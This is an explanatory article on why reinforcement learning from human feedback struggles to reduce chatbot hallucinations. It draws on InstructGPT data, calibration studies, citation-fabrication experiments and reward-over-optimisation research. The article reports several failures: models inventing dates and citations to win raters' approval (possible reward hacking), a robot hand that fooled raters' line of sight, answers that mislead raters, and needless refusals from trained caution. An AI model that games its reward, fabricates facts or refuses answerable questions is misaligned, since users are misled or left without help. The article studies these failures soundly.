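# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback struggles to reduce factual errors

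## How chatbots learn from human feedback, and the three reasons OpenAI gave

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model using human judgements of its answers. People compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model using the second model's scores as a reward. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and the method is still one of several stages in building chatbots.

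Chatbots trained this way still confidently present plausible falsehoods as fact, an error researchers call hallucination. In an example from OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), staff asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at the company, and it gave three different wrong dates. The research paper behind the article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares this behaviour to that of students who guess at hard exam questions when they are unsure.

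When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it listed this fault first among the product's limitations and gave three reasons why it is hard to fix. The reasons concern particular parts of the training. Kalai's birthday is a good example for explaining them, because few texts are likely to mention the date, no general pattern predicts it, and most people who might grade an answer could not tell at a glance whether it was right.

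### Pretraining and demonstrations

A chatbot begins as a pretrained model, which its developers have trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar.

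OpenAI points out that the training text doesn't label statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Those examples are enough for spelling, which follows regular patterns, and spelling errors disappear as models grow. But birthdays are arbitrary and can't be inferred from patterns. The model may reproduce Kalai's birthday if the text gave it many times. If the text gave it once or never, the model will probably still complete "Kalai's birthday is" with a date, because a date usually follows such words.

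Demonstration training then teaches the model to reply to questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI carried over to ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, called demonstrators, to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts (users' questions and instructions). Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The team trained GPT-3, the company's pretrained model, to reproduce the answers, and named the result InstructGPT after the later stages. Engineers also call this stage supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning. The model still learns to predict the next word, but now on text where a direct reply follows each question. Such training sets have since grown, and people write less of them. Lambert describes a 2024 recipe, Tülu 3, with about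 a million examples, most of which came from other AI models.

Suppose one prompt is "When is Kalai's birthday?" A demonstrator writes the date if they can find it, and otherwise writes that they do not know. The model learns to reproduce that reply, but the data do not show whether the pretrained model could have given the date by itself.

### Raters and the reward model

Next the developers collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor, called a rater, between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the rater ranked them from best to worst. Most of the answers came from demonstration-trained models, and some from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this set produced a very large number of comparisons.

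Factual questions were a small part of the comparison set, where open question answering made up about 12 percent of customers' prompts and generating text such as stories made up 46 percent. Raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labeling this training data, and reversed that order only when they evaluated the finished models.

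The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers fit it with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their rewards, and P(a preferred to b) is the predicted probability that a rater will choose a. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If r(a) is higher than r(b) by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is about 0.95. The difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the predicted odds that the rater picks a.

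To fit the reward model, the developers compute a penalty for each pair of answers, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. They then adjust the model to lower the average penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward was 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and 1.31 if it was 1 lower. Only differences between rewards affect the penalty, so adding the same amount to every reward would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the demonstrators' answers averaged 0.

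Suppose the model writes two replies to the birthday question. One is "10 September" and the other is "I don't know." If raters tend to choose the definite date, r goes up for replies that give one. The formula has no term for Kalai's actual birthday, so the truth can affect r only through the raters, who may look the date up, happen to know it, or go by how the answer reads.

### Reinforcement learning

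In the last stage, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the model wrote one answer to each. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert contrasts this with demonstration training, where the model learns to match a particular text word by word. Reinforcement learning works on whole answers and also steers the model away from bad ones.

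The reward model is only an approximation of what raters want, and a model that trains against it for long enough can drift towards answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, which is the demonstration-trained model:

score = r(x, y) − β · log( π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π_new(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π_start(y | x) is the probability that the demonstration-trained model gives it. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. With that value, the penalty subtracts about 0.05 from the reward for an answer that has become ten times as likely since the start of training, and about 0.14 for one that has become a thousand times as likely. The penalty applies whether the model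 drifts towards false answers or true ones.

The team also mixed some ordinary next-word prediction back into this stage, because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

If definite dates score above admissions of ignorance on the birthday question, training makes the model more likely to give a date, whether or not it is right. If raters preferred admissions of ignorance, the model becomes more likely to admit ignorance, and it may also do so on questions it could have answered.

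In its post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) reported training it in the same stages with small changes. The company started with a newer pretrained model from the GPT-3.5 series. Demonstrators wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult model suggestions as they wrote. For the comparisons, the company picked messages from raters' conversations with the chatbot, generated alternative versions and had the raters rank them. It repeated the process several times.

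### Errors, abstentions and calibration

A chatbot can respond to a factual question with the right answer, with a wrong one, or with an abstention, which is a reply that says the model does not know. "I don't know when Kalai was born" is an abstention. OpenAI reports all three rates for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstentions | Correct answers | Errors |
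|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The two models gave nearly the same share of correct answers, and the older one made almost three times as many errors.

Many abstentions do no harm, because the model would have been wrong anyway. A needless refusal is an abstention on a question the model would have answered correctly. OpenAI gave an example in 2022, when it said that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer and then answer correctly once the question was slightly reworded. The SimpleQA figures cannot show how many of the newer model's abstentions were needless. To find out, a tester would have to get the model to answer the questions it had declined.

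Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70 percent confidence, about 70 of them are correct. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply say that it does not know the answer to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

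### The statement of November 2022

In the launch post OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT sometimes gives "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that fixing this was challenging.

The first reason was that "during RL training, there's currently no source of truth". RL, or reinforcement learning, is the final stage of training, and it lacks ground truth, an independent record of what is correct that answers could be checked against. In the 2022 method, the score came from the reward model, which had learned from raters' choices and had no answer key containing facts such as Kalai's birthday. By saying "currently", OpenAI left open the possibility that a later method would provide ground truth.

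The second reason was that training the model to be more cautious "causes it to decline questions that it ...". These needless refusals can arise at more than one stage of training, because developers can teach caution through demonstrations that admit ignorance, raters who favour hedged answers, or a reward that punishes errors more heavily than abstentions.

Ouyang and colleagues had already seen something similar. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed unknowns such as the ball's weight and what the pumpkin was made of. The researchers suspected that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning candour about the limits of one's knowledge, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging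 highly. They also saw a risk that a model trained to refuse some requests would also refuse harmless ones.

OpenAI's third reason concerned demonstration training, which it called supervised training. It wrote that this stage "misleads the model" because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", whereas the demonstrator writes from their own knowledge. Knowing a fact here means being able to give it reliably from memory, and a model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer this way from those it cannot. The ideal reply to a question about Kalai's birthday is the date if the fact lies inside the boundary and an abstention if it lies outside, but the demonstrator has to write one or the other without being able to see where the boundary is.

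OpenAI linked the words "what the model knows" to *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021), an earlier post by the AI researcher Leo Gao on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Gao argued that a model becomes systematically overconfident or underconfident when it imitates people who know more or less than it does.

The launch post gave each reason in a single clause and offered no experiments to support them. The lack of a source of truth would explain why reinforcement learning leaves false statements in place, and the drawback of caution would explain why developers hesitate to train them away. The argument about demonstrators goes further, claiming that demonstration training itself causes false statements. None of the three reasons deals with pretraining, where a model first learns to follow a name and the word "birthday" with some date or other. Later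 in the post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", so it did not mean that the method had failed.

The statement describes the methods of 2022, and OpenAI has since added a note to the page saying that ChatGPT has evolved substantially. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book covers feedback from AI models as well as human raters. It also covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a family of methods that includes fact-checked rewards, which developers set by comparing an answer with an answer key or with retrieved sources. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT can also search the web by default, but in October 2026 the page still warned users that the model may express high confidence in incorrect answers.

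## Whether human feedback has reduced factual errors

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI credited RLHF with large reductions in untruthful output but gave no figures. The post included two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. But OpenAI had trained both models with RLHF, so the comparison can't show what the method adds.

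The InstructGPT paper has better evidence because Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 after pretraining, after training on demonstrations and after reinforcement learning. They did this at three model sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters.

### InstructGPT and common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions that tempt a model to repeat popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Specially trained grading models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The paper's appendix gives these results for the largest models:

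| Version | True and informative | True but uninformative | Not true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (pretrained only) | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| Demonstration-trained | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| After reinforcement learning, without the next-word prediction mix | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| InstructGPT (reinforcement learning with the mix) | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

The strongest evidence that human feedback reduces errors comes from a model trained first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. Demonstration training removed about a third of the model's false answers but replaced nearly all of them with uninformative ones. Reinforcement learning then cut the remaining false answers by about 40 percent, and the model gave far more answers that were both true and useful.

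Other figures from the same project are more modest. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that the share of true and informative answers was 22 percent for GPT-3, 21 percent after training on demonstrations and 41 percent for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues described the gains in their human evaluations as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. The test's makers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could favour any other model, but the improvement was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the remaining questions.

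The wording of the prompt mattered more. In one version of the test, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The largest demonstration-trained model then gave false answers 15 percent of the time, against 39 percent for InstructGPT, but mostly because it said little. 65 percent of its answers were true but uninformative. The InstructGPT variant trained without the next-word prediction mix did better than both, with 6 percent false answers and 59 percent true and informative ones. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore depended on the prompt and on whether training included next-word prediction.

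Myths are also relatively easy to correct with human feedback, because pretraining data often contains both the myth and its correction. Feedback can then make the model more likely to repeat the correction. It can't make a model recall Kalai's birthday in the same way if the model never learned the date.

### Invented content in summaries

The paper's other main measure is how often a model invents information in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where everything in the answer should come from text the user supplied. Raters found invented information in 41 percent of GPT-3's answers and 21 percent of InstructGPT's, and the paper presents this reduction as one of its main findings.

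That comparison leaves out the model trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI's summary gives rates of 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 7.8 percent after demonstration training and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT, and a chart in the paper shows the three models in the same order. By this measure, demonstration training lowered the rate, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of that improvement.

One reply is that the chart pools all three model sizes. Ouyang and colleagues pooled them because they had too few ratings for each size, and they plotted the sizes separately only in an appendix. Closed-domain tasks were rare, with summaries and questions about a supplied text making up about 7 percent of customers' prompts in the comparison data. Pooling could distort the result if raters had judged a different mix of sizes for each method. If the mix was the same, the demonstration-trained model must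 have invented less for at least one size, though the pooled rates can't show which. Pooling therefore weakens the result for any particular model, including the largest, but doesn't fully explain it.

Length is another possible explanation, because raters gave one yes-or-no mark per answer and a longer answer had more chances to contain an error. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI attributed the model's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers. If reinforcement learning lengthened InstructGPT's summaries, the error rate per answer could rise while the error rate per statement stayed the same.

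OpenAI's third reason, that demonstration training misleads the model, applies to facts a model has to recall from memory. In these tasks the user supplied the facts, so the low rate after demonstrations is not evidence against that reason.

### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score barely changed, from 73.7 to 74.0 percent. Scores on some individual exams changed more, rising from 52 to 63 percent on a chemistry olympiad paper and falling from 73 to 66 percent on art history. Overall, RLHF did not make the model noticeably more knowledgeable on these exams.

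The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but its calibration got worse after further training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the general pattern that instruction training and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2026 paper attributes part of the damage to the chat format, citing an experiment in which instruction-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user had supplied it.

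Worse calibration makes errors harder to catch, because a developer who wants the model to abstain when it is unsure needs confidence scores that match how often the model is right. It does not necessarily mean more wrong answers, since a model can become overconfident without changing its answers.

There is some evidence that the loss is reversible. In a quick experiment, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested a model after RLHF and found its probabilities badly miscalibrated. A single adjustment, called temperature, largely fixed this on several tests. A model gives each possible answer i a raw score z_i, and temperature T changes how those scores become probabilities:

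p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the possible answers. The researchers used T = 2.5 throughout, which turns a confidence of 97 percent into about 80 percent when there are two options. The adjustment keeps the options in the same order, so it reduces overconfidence but doesn't correct any wrong answers. The same value worked across several tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence but had not destroyed the information behind it. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

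### Fake citations at four stages of training

These results come from models from 2022 and 2023. More recent evidence comes from models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Naboulsi (2026) used such copies in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* to study references to works that do not exist. "Reward hacking" here means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal, such as looking well sourced, while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model.

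The main analysis covered twelve models from three series. Two were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, and the third was OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series had a pretrained model, one trained on demonstrations, one trained on preferences, and a final release. In the Llama series, the final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The experiment therefore tests preference training more generally, not the exact method behind ChatGPT.

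To separate missing knowledge from the incentive to answer, Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research, in three equal groups:

- Questions about well-known works, which a competent model should be able to cite.
- Questions about real but obscure works, with fewer than 50 citations each, which a model has probably not memorised.
- Unanswerable questions about works that do not exist, which Naboulsi confirmed by searching databases for similar titles.

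A model is unlikely to recall a correct reference for an obscure work and can't recall one for a work that does not exist. If it fabricated references only because it lacked knowledge, it should behave similarly in both cases. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards answers for looking well sourced, fabrication would rise fastest on the obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate was greatest.

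The models' answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked them against academic and legal databases, then used a language model with web search to recheck the unconfirmed ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fake citation, and an abstention counted as honest.

On obscure works, the estimated rate of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 percent for pretrained models to 56.7 percent at the final stage. But it rose about as steeply on well-known works, so the prediction of a steeper rise on obscure works failed. With each stage, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is compatible with no difference. Adding three more models moved the estimate to 0.93, slightly against the prediction.

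Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times as high after demonstration training and 17 times as high after preference training. The final stage of training did not increase them further. Preference training appears to have strengthened the habit of fabricating answers that demonstration training introduced.

Pretrained models give few false references partly because they rarely cite anything. Only 5 percent of the pretrained OLMo 2 model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76 percent for the final release. Part of the rise in false references therefore reflects models learning to provide the citations users asked for.

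Naboulsi's clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations, rather than asking a neutral question, raised the estimated rate of fabricated answers from trained models from 34 to 74 percent. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources gave a rate of 45 percent, so length explains only part of the increase. In the three original pretrained models, asking for citations lowered the rate. A fourth pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the trained models, and Naboulsi could not explain why. Across all twelve models, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68 percent under the neutral prompt to 32 percent when the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing.

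Naboulsi ran two further experiments to investigate the cause. The first used a simple scorer that judged citations by surface features, such as their number, without checking whether the works existed. It rated the final OLMo 2 model's answers above the pretrained model's in 86 percent of pairs. A grader who judged only by such features would therefore usually favour the trained model, but this does not establish that the real training signal worked that way. In the second experiment, a statistical classifier was applied to the smaller Llama model's internal activity as it wrote citations. Given one fake and one real citation, the classifier rated the fake one as more likely to be fake 89 percent of the time. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the same task. The model's internal activity therefore contains some trace of fabrication, although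 Naboulsi declined to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake.

Naboulsi answered the title's question with "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results, and only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question. The checking was also imperfect, because only one person labelled the sample used to validate it.

### Error rates in recent chatbots

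Naboulsi's models have between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and the results are not direct evidence about the leading commercial chatbots, which rarely invent references any more. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if the fitted trend showed that the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. They found that 44 percent had expired, including a 2023 finding that 55 percent of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation, though some other models still did.

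Gubailovsky (2026) covered the study in a TechInsider article whose Russian headline translates as "AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more". The claim about flattery is too broad. Models' praise does follow the user's stated preference more than it used to, but six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Models still hallucinated in niche subjects and invented names of software packages, though less than before.

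Harder tests still produce high error rates. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a benchmark of 950 conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and the chatbot has to cite sources for its factual claims. Outside the programming questions, an automated judge splits the answers into separate claims, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text where it can. It then calculates:

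hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / all claims that could be extracted and checked

A claim fails if its source does not exist or does not support it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, failed on about 30 percent of claims with web search and about 60 percent without. Those figures date from February 2026, and Anthropic has released newer models since. In a check of ten answers about research papers, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of decisions about whether a reference was right and 88 percent of decisions about whether it supported the claim.

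The second way of failing, citing a real paper but getting its contents wrong, helps reconcile these rates with Queen and Zou's result. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A test that checked only for invented references would miss this error.

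Error rates also depend on how difficult the questions are. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95 percent of SimpleQA's short questions correctly, which is close to the highest possible score because the answer key contains errors. They designed HalluHard around information that rarely appears in training text, and the models did worse as conversations went on and early mistakes carried forward.

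Some errors persist even when a model has the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a detail that ruled one of them out. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent across eight set-ups from four developers. In many cases the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact on its own. The researchers attribute this to strong associations from pretraining.

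Factual errors appear milder on everyday questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the sensitive political questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Outdated answers are a problem of timeliness as much as honesty, since a model may have learned something that was true when its training text was written.

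### Why comparing products cannot isolate human feedback

It is hard to tell how much human feedback contributed to the fall in fake citations since 2023. Developers used it throughout that period, but they also changed almost everything else. Newer chatbots start from different pretrained models and learn from different demonstrations. Many have gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and many can search the web or reason at length before answering.

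Any one of these changes can have a large effect. In HalluHard, turning on web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate without any further training. Someone comparing an older chatbot without search to a newer one with it could see the same improvement and wrongly attribute it to better feedback. Similarly, OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that the newer model abstains far more often, but not which part of its training made it do so.

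Testing more commercial models would not show whether human feedback has reduced factual errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audits fabricated references in ten commercial models across four academic fields, which can help a researcher choose between them. But as Naboulsi points out, the companies behind closed models don't offer pretrained versions for comparison, so the effect of later training can't be separated from the other differences between models.

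A proper test would start with two copies of a model trained on demonstrations. Researchers would train one copy with reinforcement learning on human preferences and give the other the same amount of further training on the same prompts, but with a reward unrelated to those preferences. They would then ask both copies the same questions without web search and count correct answers, errors and abstentions separately. Ouyang and colleagues came close by testing a model before and after reinforcement learning, but they had no second copy trained with a different reward. Naboulsi's published copies also lack this control, because each later stage adds new data and more training along with the preferences.

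## The view that the reward measures approval, not truth

OpenAI described a weakness in the reward when it wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Raters choose answers according to what they believe, so a false answer they believe gets as much reward as a true one. No later step in the 2022 method corrects the mistake.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, discussed the problem in two talks in 2023. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations and warned that each one can move the result further from what developers want. For a factual answer, raters' beliefs stand in for the truth, the reward model is trained on the raters' choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well on the reward model. The other talk was a public lecture at UC Berkeley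 on 19 April, which the university released as a Berkeley News podcast, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

### What "no source of truth" can mean

The phrase can mean that no answer key exists. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. Developers adopted human preferences largely to handle requests like the poem. Some factual questions, such as forecasts, also have no answer key until the event happens. Schulman saw this as a problem for models meant to produce new knowledge. According to the news site The Decoder's report on the Berkeley lecture, a sound prediction may not convince raters at first, and they would then mark it down.

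The question of Kalai's birthday does have an answer, and a determined rater might find it, but checking such answers costs too much. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often pay per example, which encourages raters to cut corners, and that any fixed budget forces a compromise between the cost and quality of feedback. More time doesn't always solve the problem. The survey cites a study in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

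Long answers are hard to reduce to a single score, and neither an answer key nor a larger budget would change that. Schulman told the Berkeley audience that completely wrong answers are rare. Usually an answer mixes correct and incorrect information, and in an extreme case it might contain one mistake in 100 lines of code. Other statements are misleading without being false. Suppose a chatbot writes a useful page about Kalai that gets the research right and the birthday wrong. Even if a checker knew every fact, the facts alone wouldn't determine how much the wrong date should lower the page's score. The designers of a fact-checked reward would also have to decide how much such errors count.

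### How an unnoticed error earns a reward

A falsehood lowers the reward only if raters notice it. One can use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how often they would have to notice falsehoods before guessing no longer raised the average reward.

Suppose raters compare replies that give a date for Kalai's birthday with an honest "I don't know". They choose the date unless they think it is wrong. They wrongly doubt a true date 10 percent of the time, so a true date wins 90 percent of its comparisons. If "I don't know" has a reward of 0, an answer that wins a share w of its comparisons against it has this reward:

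r = log( w / (1 − w) )

A true date therefore earns log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. If raters catch 30 percent of false dates, a false date wins the other 70 percent of its comparisons and earns log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. A model that has probability p of guessing the right date can expect this reward for a guess:

p × 2.20 + (1 − p) × 0.85

The result is above 0 even when p is 0, so a model with no information about the date would still score better by inventing one than by answering "I don't know."

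If raters catch 90 percent of false dates, a false date earns −2.20. The expected reward for a guess becomes 2.20 × (2p − 1), which is positive only when p is greater than one half. The same calculation gives the break-even point for other rates:

| False dates that raters catch | Reward for a false date | Chance of being right at which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.85 | Any, including zero |
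| 50% | 0 | Any above zero |
| 70% | −0.85 | Above 28% |
| 90% | −2.20 | Above 50% |
| 99% | −4.60 | Above 68% |

When raters catch fewer than half of the false answers, the reward never favours abstaining. The penalty for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations, at the strength used for InstructGPT, is too small to make much difference.

These rates are illustrative, and real rates depend on the raters and the questions. Raters easily catch an absurd answer, but they can't easily tell a correct birthday from a plausible wrong one. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem in robotics, where researchers used human feedback on two-dimensional images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference.

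Casper and colleagues distinguish problems that better practice could solve from fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. The first group includes raters' careless mistakes. The second includes tasks that people can't judge well even with time and full information, and answers that win approval by misleading people. Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and Casper and colleagues warn that this can lead raters to score their answers more favourably.

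### Facts that no rater checked

Careful raters would not be enough, because they see only a small part of what the model writes. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model scored InstructGPT's new answers on its own. If an answer gave a wrong birthday, the reward model could detect the error only if it had learned the right date, most likely in pretraining.

The reward model may have learned less than the model it was scoring. OpenAI built its reward models from the same GPT-3 family as its chatbots, but InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion. Smaller models generally retain fewer obscure facts.

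A reward model that lacks the relevant fact has to score an answer by other features of the text. Casper and colleagues give confidence as an example. If the pretrained model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and reinforcement learning will then make the chatbot more confident. This can happen even if every human label is right, because many scoring rules can fit the same comparisons.

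In the birthday example, suppose 80 percent of the dates raters compare with "I don't know" are true, and raters prefer the date 90 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. Dates then win 74 percent of these comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true dates from false ones will give them all the same reward, log(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05. An invented date that no rater has seen also gets 1.05, although raters would probably have rejected it.

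Testing the finished chatbot may not reveal the problem. Developers usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by asking people to judge the answers of a chatbot trained with it. Casper and colleagues note that the test then depends on human approval, as the training did, so both are likely to miss the same errors.

### What a ranking leaves out

In the Berkeley lecture, Schulman also criticised the use of rankings. As The Decoder reported, the reward model predicts which of two answers is better but gives no effective signal of how much better, more informative or more correct that answer is.

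The size of the difference between two rewards reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose one answer misspells a name and another recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine. If 90 percent of raters prefer the corrected version in each case, both errors lower the reward by 2.20. If only 70 percent choose the safe dose, because the others don't notice the difference, the overdose lowers the reward by 0.85, less than half as much as the misspelling.

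Casper and colleagues make the same point with two types of action. Raters always value type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in the 40 percent of cases where they recognise its merits, and at 0 in the rest. B's average rating is 4, yet raters prefer A 60 percent of the time, so a reward model fitted to their choices would rank A higher. An answer that corrects a common mistake could lose in the same way if most raters didn't see why the correction mattered.

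A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the answers is right. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. If every answer gives a wrong birthday, the rater's ranking still goes into the training data. The model can learn something useful from it, such as clearer wording, but not the correct birthday.

Schulman thought demonstrations could show a model how to admit doubt or challenge a false premise, but that it would need reinforcement learning to learn when to do so. Setting the boundary between answering and expressing doubt requires weighing the benefit of a right answer against the harm of a wrong one. In the birthday example, the boundary of one half depended only on how often raters caught false dates, so it would be the same for a drug dose if raters caught false doses equally often. Schulman thought a reward based on "what's convincing,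 what sounds right" was a poor guide to where the boundary should be.

### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Training can also amplify the reward model's mistakes, because it favors answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the raters with InstructGPT's reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy while tracking the score that the gold model would have given.

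The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score continued to climb. For reinforcement learning, the researchers found that this formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from their starting point. The constant α describes the benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit runs out. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out.

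Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, though the researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still use such a penalty in 2026.

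Answer length shows how a proxy can fail. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit, and training will produce answers longer than any rater would want. OpenAI cited the paper when it attributed part of ChatGPT's wordiness to over-optimisation. Specific dates and references could cause a similar problem. If they usually appear in correct answers, the reward model may learn to score them highly, and the chatbot may learn to supply them whether or not they are right.

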